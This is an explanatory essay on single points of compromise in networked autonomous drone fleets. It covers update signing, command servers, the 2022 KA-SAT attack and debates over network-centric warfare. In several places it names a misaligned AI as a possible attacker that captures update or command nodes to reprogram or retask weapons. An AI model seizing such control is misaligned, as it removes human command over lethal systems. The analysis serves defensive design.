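# Centralized software updates and networked command as single points of compromise in autonomous weapon fleets

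## How an autonomous fleet is built, updated and commanded

An uncrewed weapon is a military vehicle with nobody on board. These vehicles include aerial drones, boats, submersibles and ground vehicles, and engineers build all of them in much the same layers. For decades, each uncrewed aircraft usually had its own remote crew, with a pilot flying it from a console much as a pilot in a cockpit would. Armed forces now buy uncrewed vehicles by the thousand, load the same software onto many of them and direct them through common command systems.

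A fleet is a large set of uncrewed weapons or vehicles that share software, command systems or both. Ten thousand drones of fifty makes, each with its own handheld controller and code, are only a stockpile, but they would be a fleet if they got their software from one server or their orders from one program, even if they were on different continents.

### The layers of a vehicle and of the system around it

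The lowest layer is the hardware, which includes the airframe or hull, the motors, the battery or fuel, and the warhead or sensor. Changing any of it requires someone to work on the vehicle in person with tools.

Above it sits flight control, a small computer that reads the motion sensors and corrects the motors many times a second so that the vehicle stays upright and holds its course. Someone flying a cheap quadcopter does not balance it; the flight controller does. The next layer, which many cheap drones lack, is autonomy software, the onboard software that navigates, coordinates with other vehicles and carries out a mission. Given an instruction such as "search this area", it works out a route and passes headings and speeds down to flight control. It may also pick out vehicles or people in the camera image. A radio link connects all this to the outside, carrying commands in one direction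 and video and position reports in the other. (Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead.)

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, a government agency that advises organisations on protecting their systems, mainly divides a drone system into on-board and off-board parts. The only off-board parts it lists are a control station, an interface for monitoring and issuing commands, and somewhere to display and store data. These are enough for one drone, but a fleet needs much more.

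First, a fleet needs command software, through which people or machines give vehicles their tasks and see what they are doing. Ukraine's DELTA is a large-scale working example. *Ukraine’s Defence Forces have neutralized over 400,000 russian drones* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, describes DELTA as the digital core of command and control and reports that service members entered 1.8 million results of completed missions in its Mission Control module in September 2026. This figure shows how much wartime activity one piece of software can record, but not how many orders went out through it.

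A fleet also needs an update service, the servers and accounts that store approved versions of the software and deliver them. A technician can install a new version on each vehicle by cable or memory card, or the vehicle can receive it through a network, which is called an over-the-air update. The updates come from the vendor, the company that writes and maintains the code. The vendor need not be the company that built the vehicle. For example, the US Air Force buys the airframes and the autonomy software separately for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets meant to fly beside crewed fighters.

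The last layer is the military headquarters, where one side buys and regulates systems and another commands them. In the United States, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made this split explicit in June 2026, in the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026). (The Trump administration now uses "Department of War" for the Department of Defense.) The memorandum put one office in charge of the smaller classes of military drone, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, and the software for autonomy, AI and swarming. The office sets and enforces common technical standards, decides when a system is ready for mass production and may halt its fielding. Hegseth exempted the largest existing weapons programmes and stated that the office's power to draw in staff from elsewhere in the department "does not extend to the operational employment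 of military forces". The office can therefore set software standards for thousands of vehicles, but commanders in the field still decide whether to send them on missions.

### One drone, from factory to reuse

The example here is a small attack drone that a unit can recover if it finds no target. The example is a composite, since armies arrange the stages differently, but each stage has a recognisable set of people who can alter what the drone will do.

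The maker assembles each drone at the factory and installs its first software. The maker's engineers can put anything they like into it, and so can the suppliers of its chips, radios and third-party code, though less visibly. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security notes that ordinary commercial drones generally use commodity parts with low-security supply chains, whereas professional drones, including military ones, typically have components whose origin the buyer can trace. Buyers also run trials. *DOW Accepts 1st Batch of UAS, Advances Drone Dominance Program Gauntlet II* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the qualifying round for the second phase of the Pentagon's programme for cheap attack drones put 79 different drones through tests at Camp Grayling in Michigan. Flight trials show whether a drone flies and hits its target, but they are a much weaker test of what its code would do in situations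 the trials didn't include.

Next, before the drone goes to a unit, technicians install the approved version of the autonomy software along with encryption keys, radio settings, maps and limits, such as areas the drone must not enter. At this point, the developers who wrote the software, the officials who approved it and the technician who installs it can each change the drone's behaviour. Developers now also use AI tools to write code. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* covers a Pentagon instruction, in force since September 8, 2026, that holds developers fully accountable for AI-generated code and requires a human to review and approve any AI-generated change to security- or safety-critical functions. The instruction also makes reuse of existing code the default across the department, which saves money but means that one module may end up in several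 kinds of vehicle.

Mission orders come after that, and they change what the drone does without changing its code. An operator uses the command software to give the drone an area, a route, a time and the conditions under which it may attack. The same drone with the same software can watch a bridge on Monday and strike a truck on Tuesday. At this stage, its behaviour can be altered by the operator, the commanders above, and whoever administers accounts on the command software, since an administrator can usually grant others an operator's permissions. The Pentagon wants a single commander to be able to direct many vehicles at once through a planned Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator.

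After launch, the operator can redirect the drone or call off the attack only while the link holds. If the link drops, the drone must rely on its sensors and on the software and orders it launched with. In a swarm it may also receive messages from its neighbours, so a change of plan that reaches one drone can spread to the rest.

A vehicle that returns from a mission may need new software because the enemy has changed its jamming or the vendor has found a fault. Developers write the new version, the military tests and approves it, someone attaches a cryptographic signature so that the vehicle can check where it came from, and the update service sends it out. An update can go to every vehicle of the type, including those still in storage, whereas an operator's order goes to the vehicles assigned to that operator.

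The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security tells organisations to update drones only when necessary, to do it on separate, isolated systems, and to ask beforehand whether an update can be reversed, since a patch may introduce new weaknesses. This advice suits a police force or a mapping firm, but armies at war have a reason to update more often. In *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence*, a guest commentary for the London defence institute RUSI, Andreas Urbanski writes that Ukraine has learned to compress its cycles of drone innovation to weeks. A force that waits for an ideal maintenance window may meanwhile be flying drones that no longer work.

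Before the second flight, the ground crew swaps the battery, copies the logs and video, and loads new orders. The recordings may go back to the vendor, whose engineers use them to improve the next version. The same airframe takes off again, but its behaviour may have changed in ways nobody can see by looking at it.

Throughout these stages, people can reprogram the drone by changing its software, retask it by changing its orders, or disable it, for instance by cancelling its keys or sending a command to land. Some of these powers exist for safety. The Canadian guidance asks organisations that build their own drones to make sure that "emergency remote takeover systems" exist so that a human can step in.

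### Remote control, supervised autonomy and full onboard autonomy

Human involvement during the flight varies by degrees, but three levels are useful to distinguish. Under remote control, a person steers the vehicle or at least starts each significant action. Under supervised autonomy, the software starts actions itself while a person watches and can intervene. Under full onboard autonomy, the vehicle completes its mission without human direction or a link to an operator.

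American doctrine has recently moved along this scale, at least on paper. In April 2026, officials approved a revision of the US military's rules for choosing targets without announcing it. Bloomberg journalists reviewed the revision for *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carried by NDTV. The revised text describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a human initiating actions, and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously and that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. This reply is compatible with the new passages, which come from a chapter about the future, but it is unclear how long the present practice will last.

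*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) opens with the complaint that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. This is partly because autonomy describes a task more than a vehicle. A single drone may take off by itself, follow its route under supervision and attack only when a pilot commands it.

A second ambiguity in the word "autonomous" matters more for fleets. It can mean that no human makes the decision or that the vehicle needs no link, and a system can have one property without the other. If a program in a distant data centre steers a hundred drones by radio, no human is choosing their movements, but the drones have almost no onboard autonomy and will be lost or idle once the radio fails. Conversely, a drone may fly for hours without a link towards a target that a human chose before launch.

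Hosford (2026), in *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, describes a state television film in which engineers from the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation present a swarm of 96 drones controlled by one person and claim that the drones can finish the mission together "even with zero signal". Hosford finds some support for this in similar claims from China's civilian drone firms. The film is still a maker's account of its own product on state television, so it is weak evidence of how the swarm would behave in battle.

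### How many there are

On November 4, 2026, the Pentagon announced what it had delivered that year to US Central Command, the headquarters for American forces in the Middle East. According to MeriTalk, it delivered more than 25,000 systems at a cost of about $782 million. More than 24,000 of them, or about 95 percent, were systems for defending troops against enemy drones. The rest were over 1,300 one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on impact, and over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels.

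Even 1,300 is a fast rise, since Central Command announced its first squadron of one-way attack drones only in December 2025 (CENTCOM, *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East*, 2025). The War Department plans to buy far more. The U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (2025) describes a two-year, $1 billion purchase in four phases, the first for 30,000 drones at $5,000 each. Delivery has lagged. By Urbanski's count in the RUSI commentary, fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 systems on order had arrived by mid-2026. ExecutiveGov (2026) reports that a new four-star Autonomous Warfare Command will command the drones and is due to begin operating by October 1, 2027. It also reports that the purchasing office is relying on "modular software baselines", agreed versions of software built from interchangeable parts.

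Ukraine's production is on another scale, at around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025 according to Urbanski. *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026) reports the president's claim for 2026 and his target of 20 million. These figures count production, and the war uses up drones almost as fast as factories make them, so far fewer are ready to fly on any given day.

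The figures for China are the least certain. J. Michael Dahm of the Mitchell Institute, an American airpower research group, estimates from satellite images that China has placed 200 or more old fighter jets, converted into attack drones, at bases near the Taiwan Strait (Republic World, *China Stations Jets-Turned-Drones at Bases Near Taiwan Strait, Report Says*, 2026). He expects China to use them more like cruise missiles than like remotely controlled or autonomous aircraft. Defence Blog's *China places massive order for kamikaze drones* reports an order for "almost a million" small attack drones for delivery by 2026, based on one unnamed representative of the manufacturer.

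None of these totals gives the size of a fleet in the strict sense, because none shows how many vehicles share software or a command system. Ukraine's millions of drones may be quite varied. UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026) reports that the defence ministry approved 1,526 new models of weapons and equipment in the first eight months of 2026, including various uncrewed systems. A smaller American force built on common baselines could be more uniform.

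### Misaligned AI

Software already does some of the work in this chain, from writing code to steering vehicles, and AI systems may come to do more of it. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject, and it could do so very competently. It differs from an AI that makes mistakes, such as a targeting program that identifies a tractor as a tank, and from one that an enemy has fooled with a false satellite signal or a doctored image.

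## What makes a node a single point of compromise

A node is any person, account, key, server, program or company that can affect vehicles in the fleet. Capturing a node means gaining the use of its powers against the wishes of the people entitled to direct it, whether by hacking, theft, bribery or legal compulsion. The attacker could be a foreign intelligence service, a disloyal officer or a misaligned AI. A node is a single point of compromise if capturing it alone gives the attacker one of three powers over a large part of the fleet.

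### The three powers and reach

People hold three powers over a drone from factory to reuse: they can reprogram it, retask it and disable it. Someone who can reprogram a drone can also retask and disable it, because they can write software that ignores its operators or never starts the motors. An operator who can retask a drone can also disable it crudely, by ordering it to fly out to sea until its battery runs out, but the power to retask doesn't include the power to reprogram. If the software keeps a drone out of a certain area, a false order to go there will fail unless operators can also lift that limit.

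Control over updates can also have longer-lasting effects than control over commands. Once the rightful operators regain their command software, they can replace a false order with a real one, at least for drones still in contact. Altered software stays on the drone after the intruder loses access, and the intruder could write it to reject any later repair.

*Uptane* (Kuppusamy, Brown and colleagues, 2016), which describes a design for protecting software updates to cars, ranks four attacker goals in rising order of impact: reading a vehicle's updates, denying it updates, making it fail and controlling how it performs. The last two correspond roughly to disabling and reprogramming. Nothing on the list corresponds to retasking, presumably because a car's driver decides where it goes. Retasking an armed drone can do as much harm as reprogramming it, because its standard software can already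 attack whatever target an operator selects.

Reach is the number or share of vehicles over which an attacker who captures a node gains a given power. One node can have a different reach for each power, so a figure for reach means little unless the power is specified. Reach is also an upper limit, since drones in crates or out of radio contact will not receive a false order today, though they may install a false update next month.

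How many vehicles make up "a large part" of a fleet is a matter of judgement. A quarter of a 40-drone fleet is ten drones, while a quarter of a 10,000-drone fleet is 2,500, nearly twice the number of one-way attack drones that the Pentagon had delivered to Central Command in 2026 by early November. Giving both the number and the share of vehicles affected is more useful than arguing over the threshold for calling a node a single point of compromise.

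### A fleet of 10,000 drones

A hypothetical fleet has 10,000 drones, of which 6,000 run vendor A's autonomy software and 4,000 run vendor B's. Four regional command servers each task 2,500 drones. One update server delivers new software to the whole fleet, and every drone installs only packages that carry a valid signature from the same signing key.

| What the attacker holds | Power gained | Reach |
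|---|---|---|
| One drone, taken in the field | Potentially all three | 1 |
| One regional command server | Retask | 2,500 (25%) |
| Vendor A's build system, if officials sign its output without independent checks | Reprogram | 6,000 (60%) |
| Vendor B's build system, on the same condition | Reprogram | 4,000 (40%) |
| The update server alone | None immediately, but can withhold updates | 0 to reprogram; 10,000 for withholding |
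| The signing key alone | None without a way to deliver software | 0 |
| The update server and the signing key | Reprogram | 10,000 (100%) |

The command server is the simplest case. An attacker who captures one can send orders to the 2,500 drones in its region, and the software signing key does not prevent this because orders are not software. The other 7,500 drones are unaffected. But if one administrator has an account on all four servers, that account can be used to retask all 10,000 drones, which the diagram of four separate servers does not show.

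A build system is the set of machines that turn source code into a finished software package. An intruder there can add code before the package is signed. If the officials who hold the signing key sign whatever vendor A delivers, the signature is genuine, the army's update server sends out the package, and 6,000 drones install it, even though the intruder never had the key. In *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010) treat the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. They cite a 2008 attack on the software company Red Hat, in which an intruder got the company's signing system to sign several malicious versions of a widely used program. Red Hat believed that the key itself stayed safe, because extracting it required physical access to special hardware, but the signatures on the malicious versions were still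 valid.

Vendor A's build system is no longer a single point of compromise if a second team rebuilds the package from source on its own machines and compares the two versions. An intruder in the build system would then also have to capture the second team to reprogram any drones. Protections on delivery do not stop attacks on a supplier's build system, which Kuppusamy and colleagues expressly exclude from what their design covers.

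An attacker who captures only the update server cannot reprogram any drone that checks signatures, but can keep telling all 10,000 drones that they already have the latest version. Samuel and colleagues call this a freeze attack. The usual remedy is to put an expiry date on the signed statement of which version is current, so that drones can detect when it is out of date. Withholding updates does not at first give the attacker any of the three powers, but in a war where the enemy changes its jamming every few weeks, it could slowly disable the fleet.

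The signing key has the opposite weakness, since its holder also needs a way to deliver a package to the drones. The Update Framework's *Security*, a page from the open-source project that grew out of Samuel and colleagues' work, makes a stronger claim, that an attacker who gets the key in a one-key system can compromise the machines that rely on it. This is a fair summary for the public internet, where there are several ways to intercept an update request or pose as the server that answers it. A fleet that takes its updates by cable from a closed network would be harder to reach, but the zero in the table depends on that network staying closed.

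With both the server and the key, an attacker can reprogram the whole fleet. If the attacker must capture each separately, neither is a single point of compromise. But if the army keeps the key on the update server, one break-in takes both, so finding a fleet's single points of compromise means counting the break-ins an attacker needs rather than the components in the system. Something close to this happened at Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, also in 2008. Samuel and colleagues recount that an intruder broke into the server where staff signed official software, which held the key behind a passphrase that staff typed in on the same machine. Had the intruder obtained the passphrase, they could have taken control of any Fedora computer that installed an update. Uptane's deployment guidance accordingly calls for carmakers' suppliers to keep their signing keys where nobody can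 reach them from the server that stores the updates.

### Failures, vulnerabilities and lawful command

TechTarget's *single point of failure (SPOF)* defines a single point of failure as one fault or malfunction that can make an entire system stop operating. Some definitions cover both breakdown and sabotage. CMS's *Understanding and avoiding Single Points of Failure (SPOF)* (2025), guidance from the US agency that runs Medicare and Medicaid, applies the term to any component that could disrupt critical operations if "compromised or disrupted". The distinction is useful for weapons because if the update server in the example burns down, the drones stop getting updates, but nobody gains control of them.

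The usual way to protect a fleet against the loss of a command server can make the capture of one more damaging. Suppose an army has four servers, each commanding 2,500 drones, and lets each server take over the others' drones in case a missile strike destroys one. Losing a server would then do little harm, but an attacker who captured one could retask all 10,000 drones instead of 2,500. The army could avoid this by requiring a person outside the server to approve each takeover, though this would cause some delay when a server really has been destroyed.

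A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit, such as a flaw in a drone's radio that lets someone nearby take it over. Sheh, Geappen and Harriss note in *Autonomous Cybersecurity and AI Risk Management for Uncrewed Systems* that attacks on earlier uncrewed systems usually affected only the individual system. An attacker using the radio flaw, for example, would have to get within range of each drone in turn. An attack can affect more than one system when many devices are alike and share a network. *Safety and Security for Intelligent Infrastructure* (2017) warns that with tens of thousands of similar devices in place, an attacker may be able to compromise many of them at once. It recommends dividing systems into compartments, as shipbuilders do with hulls.

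A programmer can fix a vulnerability, but a single point of compromise can exist even when the code has no flaws, because someone can bribe or threaten the official who holds the signing key. Removing a single point of compromise therefore means changing who can do what within the system, such as whether one official can sign an update alone.

Lawful command is the hardest of the three to separate from compromise, because a general in charge of all 10,000 drones may give the same orders an intruder would. The orders alone don't show whether the sender is entitled to give them. MITRE's *CWE-654*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, warns that a system relying on a single check, such as a password, may be unable to distinguish the rightful user's actions from an attacker's. The general's lawful command is not a compromise, but his account is a node that reaches as far as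 his authority. Giving one officer direct control of more drones makes that officer's login more valuable to an attacker, unless some orders need a second person's approval. If the general turns the fleet against the government that appointed him, his own use of the account becomes a compromise, since his entitlement to use it came from that government.

### The attack on the KA-SAT network

The best-documented attack of this kind knocked tens of thousands of modems offline on 24 February 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The modems were on KA-SAT, a satellite broadband network owned by the American company Viasat, which Ukrainian forces used for communications. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia. *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, a case page from NATO's cyber defence centre, CCDCOE, records that Russia has repeatedly denied carrying out offensive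 cyber operations.

The attackers began the evening before, at a gateway that administrators used to log in to the network remotely. After several failed attempts they got in and moved to the part of the network that staff used to run it. From there, according to Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022), they sent "legitimate, targeted management commands" to a large number of home modems at once. The commands overwrote data in memory that the modems needed to connect, and the largest group of modems went offline in about 45 minutes. The attackers did not have to break into each modem, because the modems carried out commands sent from that part of the network.

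Viasat's statement of March 2022 gave no exact total for the modems that failed, only several thousand customers affected in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. It also mentioned shipping nearly 30,000 replacement modems, but some of the failed modems recovered through over-the-air updates and didn't need replacing. CyberScoop's *Satellite hack on eve of Ukraine war was a coordinated, multi-pronged assault* reports a better figure from 2023. Mark Colaluca, Viasat's chief information security officer, said at the Black Hat security conference that year that 40,000 to 45,000 of the 110,000 to 120,000 modems on the network had failed, or roughly a third to two-fifths.

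The management network therefore meets the definition of a single point of compromise for the power to disable modems. The attackers may have been able to disable more modems than they did, since Colaluca thought they had specific targets in mind. All the lost modems belonged to one consumer section of the network, which another company's subsidiary ran on Viasat's behalf. Airline and government customers whom Viasat managed directly, on the same satellite, kept their service. This is about the closest thing in the public record to a test of compartments under attack, though it is not publicly known whether the attackers tried to cross the boundary.

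Viasat's account of how the attackers got in has changed. In 2022 the company blamed a misconfigured gateway. In 2023 Colaluca said that it still did not know how they had first gained access, and that it had considered an insider. The entry point was the vulnerability, but it does not affect how the node is classified, because the management network would have had the same reach however the attackers got in.

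A second, more important disagreement is whether the attackers used Viasat's system for distributing software. Viasat stated in 2022 that it had no evidence they had used its normal process. The Record's *NSA, Viasat say 2022 hack was two incidents*, a report on the Black Hat talk, describes the attackers reaching a server that delivered software updates and using it to send out wiper malware, which erases a device's memory. If Viasat's statement is right, the attackers could only disable the modems. If The Record's account is right, they could also reprogram them, and chose to wreck them when they could have installed something less noticeable, such as software that kept working while it listened. CyberScoop's report of the same talk mentions only the computer system that communicated with the modems, which fits either version. The Record's account deserves somewhat more weight because the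 investigation was still under way when Viasat published its statement, but that account is a reporter's paraphrase.

The attackers also flooded Viasat's servers with more than 100,000 requests in five minutes to keep disconnected modems from rejoining. The attack caused 5,800 wind turbines in Germany to malfunction, although as far as is known they were not targets. Colaluca said Viasat had not known a wind farm depended on the service. Reach is the number of devices a node controls, so it can badly understate the harm when other things depend on those devices.

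A home modem sits in one place and stays connected, so a single burst of commands can reach it. Much of a drone fleet is switched off in storage at any moment, which would limit the damage from a sudden attack. But damaged drones would be harder to replace, because an army can't simply ship a new one to a unit at the front as Viasat shipped modems to its distributors.

### The bad adviser and the honest mistake

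Suppose a general orders a strike on a bridge because an adviser working for the enemy has told him that tanks are about to cross it. The general has the authority to give the order, he uses his own account, and nobody has tampered with a server or a drone. The adviser has still affected the fleet and is therefore a node.

Whether the adviser is a single point of compromise depends on how closely the general checks the advice. Samuel and colleagues' rule about signatures applies well here. If every proposal the adviser makes becomes an order, the adviser effectively has the general's account. If the general consults a second source and often says no, the adviser can obtain only orders that look sensible to a sceptical person. That influence can still do great damage, but it doesn't let the adviser retask the fleet at will. Most real advisers fall between these two cases, and a program that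 recommends targets to a tired officer may be closer to the first. An army could test how well proposals are checked by mixing deliberately bad ones with the real ones and counting how many are approved.

An accidental defect doesn't meet the definition either, because nobody gains anything from it. In 2012 a software fault made a new system at the trading firm Knight Capital buy and sell repeatedly, losing $440 million in 45 minutes according to Internal Auditor's *The Single Point of Failure*. A flaw in shared autonomy software could likewise make thousands of drones fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. Sheh and colleagues note that the equivalent of taking away a bad driver's licence would be to ground every vehicle with the same software. Such a flaw becomes a compromise only when someone learns of it and finds a way to trigger it across the fleet.

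Accidents give some evidence about reach. If a faulty update from vendor A grounds 6,000 drones, the army learns that one package from vendor A can pass its checks and get onto that many drones, and that a malicious package might have done the same.

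## Separate forces, networked forces and the critics of networking

An attacker who captures one node can reach only as far as that node's connections extend. For most of the twentieth century weapons had very few connections, so an enemy who overran a command post gained control of that post alone. From the 1990s American planners set out to network their forces, because separation caused delays and sometimes deaths. The early debate over this plan was mostly about how well a networked force would fight, and much less about who might get into the network.

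### What separation cost and what it protected

A stovepiped force is one whose units run separate systems that share little or no data. American forces became stovepiped mainly because each service chose its own radios and computers, and each weapons programme built its own complete chain from sensor to launcher. *Network Centric Warfare* (Alberts, Garstka and Stein, 1999), an early book-length argument for joining these systems, compares this way of buying equipment to making rifles one at a time by hand. An air gap, the absence of any network connection between a system and the outside, is more often deliberate. For example, the Pentagon keeps its secret network off the public internet so that outsiders cannot simply log in.

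The lack of networking slowed American forces in the 1991 Gulf War. Aircraft carriers could not receive the daily plan for the air campaign electronically, so the Navy flew copies out to the ships. Even units that could talk to each other could lack shared awareness. Alberts, Garstka and Stein describe a controller aboard a radar aircraft directing fighters by voice. The controller could usually send a fighter towards a suspicious aircraft but often couldn't tell the aircraft's exact position or whose it was. The fighter's crew had to find it again with their own radar and sometimes fly close enough to look at it.

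Such gaps contributed to one of the worst friendly-fire accidents of the period. On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency from the fighters. Their transponders, which identify an aircraft to others, were sending the wrong code for the area because nobody had told the Army crews that the area had its own. Other causes were that the pilots misidentified the helicopters by eye and that a radar aircraft that had earlier been in contact with the helicopters failed to warn the fighters.

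Commanders can reduce the risk of friendly fire by restricting who may shoot at what, but Alberts, Garstka and Stein point out that these restrictions also reduce the number of enemy targets destroyed and let more enemy aircraft through. Unconnected systems therefore made a force less effective even when no friendly fire occurred.

The same separation limited what an intruder could do. In the book's example of a battery of Hawk anti-aircraft missiles, the commander has his own radar and absolute control over his missiles. Other units cannot use his radar data or assign his missiles to a target. Alberts, Garstka and Stein present this as a waste, and for a defender short of missiles it is one. But someone who captured the battery's command post would gain only that battery's missiles and would have to start again to get the next battery's.

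### The case for joining forces together

The idea reached a wide military audience through Cebrowski and Garstka's *Network Centric Warfare* (1998), an article in the US naval magazine *Proceedings*. Arthur Cebrowski was a vice admiral and John Garstka a technical adviser to the Joint Staff, which serves the heads of the armed services. They argued that the armed forces should think less about individual ships and aircraft and more about the network joining them, and they expected the military to gain from computer networks as American companies had. In his reply, *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Colonel T. X. Hammes of the US Marine Corps objected that they supported a claim about war by citing studies of business.

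Alberts, Garstka and Stein explain more fully how the gains would arise. To hit a target, a force must detect it, identify it, decide to attack, pass the decision to a weapon, and aim and fire, all before the target moves or hides. In a stovepiped force, a single crew often has to do nearly all of this with its own sensors. In a networked force, one aircraft can detect a target that another shoots. Units that have the same information and know what their commander wants can also coordinate without waiting for orders, which Alberts, Garstka and Stein call self-synchronization.

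The book illustrates the value of sharing with a calculation. If each organisation has a 5 percent chance of holding a piece of information a planner needs, a planner with access to *n* organisations finds it with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is 5 percent with one organisation, about 40 percent with ten and about 72 percent with 25.

Their best evidence came from F-15C fighters. In an Air Force experiment, some crews flew with a data link and others without it. The link showed the positions of friendly and enemy aircraft, the weapons each friendly aircraft still carried and which enemies other crews were already attacking. The kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each friendly one lost, was more than 100 percent higher with the link. A later RAND study by Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues (2005) gives figures for the Air Force's trials of the mid-1990s, which covered more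 than 12,000 sorties. With the link, the ratio rose from 3.10 to 8.11 by day and from 3.62 to 9.40 at night, making it about 2.6 times as high in both cases.

This is a large effect from a large trial, and the Air Force acted on it by fitting F-15s with such a link under what *F-15 Fighter Data Link (FDL)* calls an "Urgent Need". But the trial measured the benefit of a working link carrying true information in practice combat, so it does not estimate what happens when an enemy gets into the link. The evidence was thinner for other kinds of fighting. The National Academies' *Network-Centric Naval Forces* (2000) found that the US Navy lacked the measurements it needed to judge most networked operations, even though it had in many cases led the way in them.

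Alberts, Garstka and Stein also expected computing to move out of weapons and into the network. A cheap weapon would only have to fly to a given point at a given time, and the network would supply everything else. They wrote that such weapons would "only need to know how to obey". Such a weapon cannot detect that its orders make no sense, so whoever controls the network chooses its targets.

Alberts and Hayes (2003), in *Power to the Edge*, were more concerned with people, and wanted those at the edge of an organisation, where it meets the outside world, to have the information and authority that armies usually keep at the centre. Headquarters traditionally worked out who needed a report and sent it to them. Alberts and Hayes wanted units to post what they knew straight away, so that anyone who needed it could find it. This removes a common cause of delay, but it works only if many people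 have access to a great deal of information, which makes each of their accounts more useful to a thief.

### Barnett, Vego and Schneider

The best-known early criticism is Thomas Barnett's "The Seven Deadly Sins of Network-Centric Warfare", published in the U.S. Naval Institute's magazine *Proceedings* in 1999. Barnett, who taught at the Naval War College, regarded a networked military as inevitable but objected to what its supporters wanted to do with it.

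His first sin, lust, is the desire for an enemy worthy of the technology. He thought no such enemy would appear, since few countries could afford to compete. That prediction has held up poorly. China is developing a concept called Multi-Domain Precision Warfare, which Demarest (2024), in *Pentagon's CJADC2 milestone is signal to China, officials say*, describes as either its own version of the American project or a countermeasure to it. Ukraine, a far poorer country, runs much of its drone war through DELTA.

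Sloth is the failure to prepare for peacekeeping, disaster relief and other work short of war, which Barnett thought was the most likely future for American forces. A networked force can do this work by connecting agencies and local people to each other, and Barnett wanted it to. He had a point about priorities, since AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, later found poor answers to his questions in the lessons of the Iraq War.

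Barnett uses "avarice" for the American habit of buying a few expensive things when a network needs many cheap ones. His test was that no node should be worth more than the connectivity it provides. Cheap drones pass this test because an army can lose a hundred of them and carry on. But the servers and accounts behind the drones can easily fail the test, and a buyer who counts only vehicles will wrongly believe the problem is solved.

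Under pride, Barnett attacked the hope that a networked force could "lock out" an enemy, leaving it no useful moves, by striking its information systems. He saw this as the old promise, shared by later doctrines of paralysis, that bombing the right targets would bring quick victory. He also thought that Americans exaggerated their own weakness to such attacks and then assumed that everyone else shared it. He wrote that American society was stronger than it realised because it was so spread out. He does not consider, under any of his seven sins, that someone might break into the military network and use it.

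Barnett's fifth sin, anger, is haste. A commander who gets data faster may feel obliged to act faster, and may then react to an enemy who hasn't yet understood the previous move. Barnett wanted to spend the time saved on thinking. An enemy may not allow that, and the US Army has largely taken this view. Military Times' *Anduril awarded contract to expand US Army's next-gen battlefield command system* (2026) quotes Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, as saying that the side that can find a target and strike it fastest wins. Both can be right, since a missile crew has seconds to act and a headquarters planning next week's attack has days. Haste does help an intruder, however, because double-checking odd orders is the first thing a hurried staff stops doing.

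Barnett uses "envy" for the wish to copy businesses whose parts respond to the market without central direction. He objected that societies give governments, and armies above all, the tasks they do not trust to systems that work this way. In the 1999 book, self-synchronization has a narrower meaning, in which units act on their own within a commander's stated intent. His objection therefore weakens the comparison with business more than the practice itself.

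The last sin, gluttony, concerns the common operating picture, a shared display of where everyone is. Barnett feared that it would bury people in data and turn senior officers into "control freaks", and that staffs would adjust it to suit their commander, so that it would be neither shared nor real. Alberts, Garstka and Stein accepted that overload was a real danger and proposed training and better tools, but neither remedy deals with a false picture. A false entry on a map shared by ten units can mislead all ten at once, even if no one has stolen a command account, whereas an error on a map kept by one unit misleads only that unit.

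Milan Vego, also of the Naval War College, raised different objections in several articles in the 2000s. He thought enthusiasts for networks confused success in individual engagements with success in war, which depends on how a commander combines many engagements over time. He also thought good communications tempt senior commanders to run small actions themselves. Alberts, Garstka and Stein had denied that networking must lead to centralised control, and claimed that early experiments pointed the other way. A network can support either centralised or decentralised control, and the choice depends partly on the permissions its administrators grant. Those permissions also determine what an attacker can do with a stolen account.

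Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist, comes closest to the subject of compromise with her capability-vulnerability paradox. The digital systems that make a military effective also make it dependent on them, which gives an enemy a reason to attack them first. If both sides depend on such systems, each may fear losing the ability to fight if it waits, so both have a reason to strike early in a crisis. The paradox weakens if the enemy cannot exploit the dependence or if the force can fight on without its networks, so a military can reduce it by practising with the network switched off. Her argument is mainly about losing a capability, but an intruder who can retask a fleet of drones both deprives the owner of weapons and gains them.

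### The Army's new command network and the memo of September 2025

The Pentagon's current version of the idea is Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, or CJADC2, which aims to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across all the services and with allies. *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says* (Demarest, 2024) reports that Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced a first basic version in February 2024. CJADC2 is a collection of programmes, each with its own builders. ExecutiveBiz's *USMC to Evaluate Ditto Software for Project Dynamis Advanced Networking* describes the Marine Corps' contribution, including a trial of software that lets devices share data directly, without relying on central servers.

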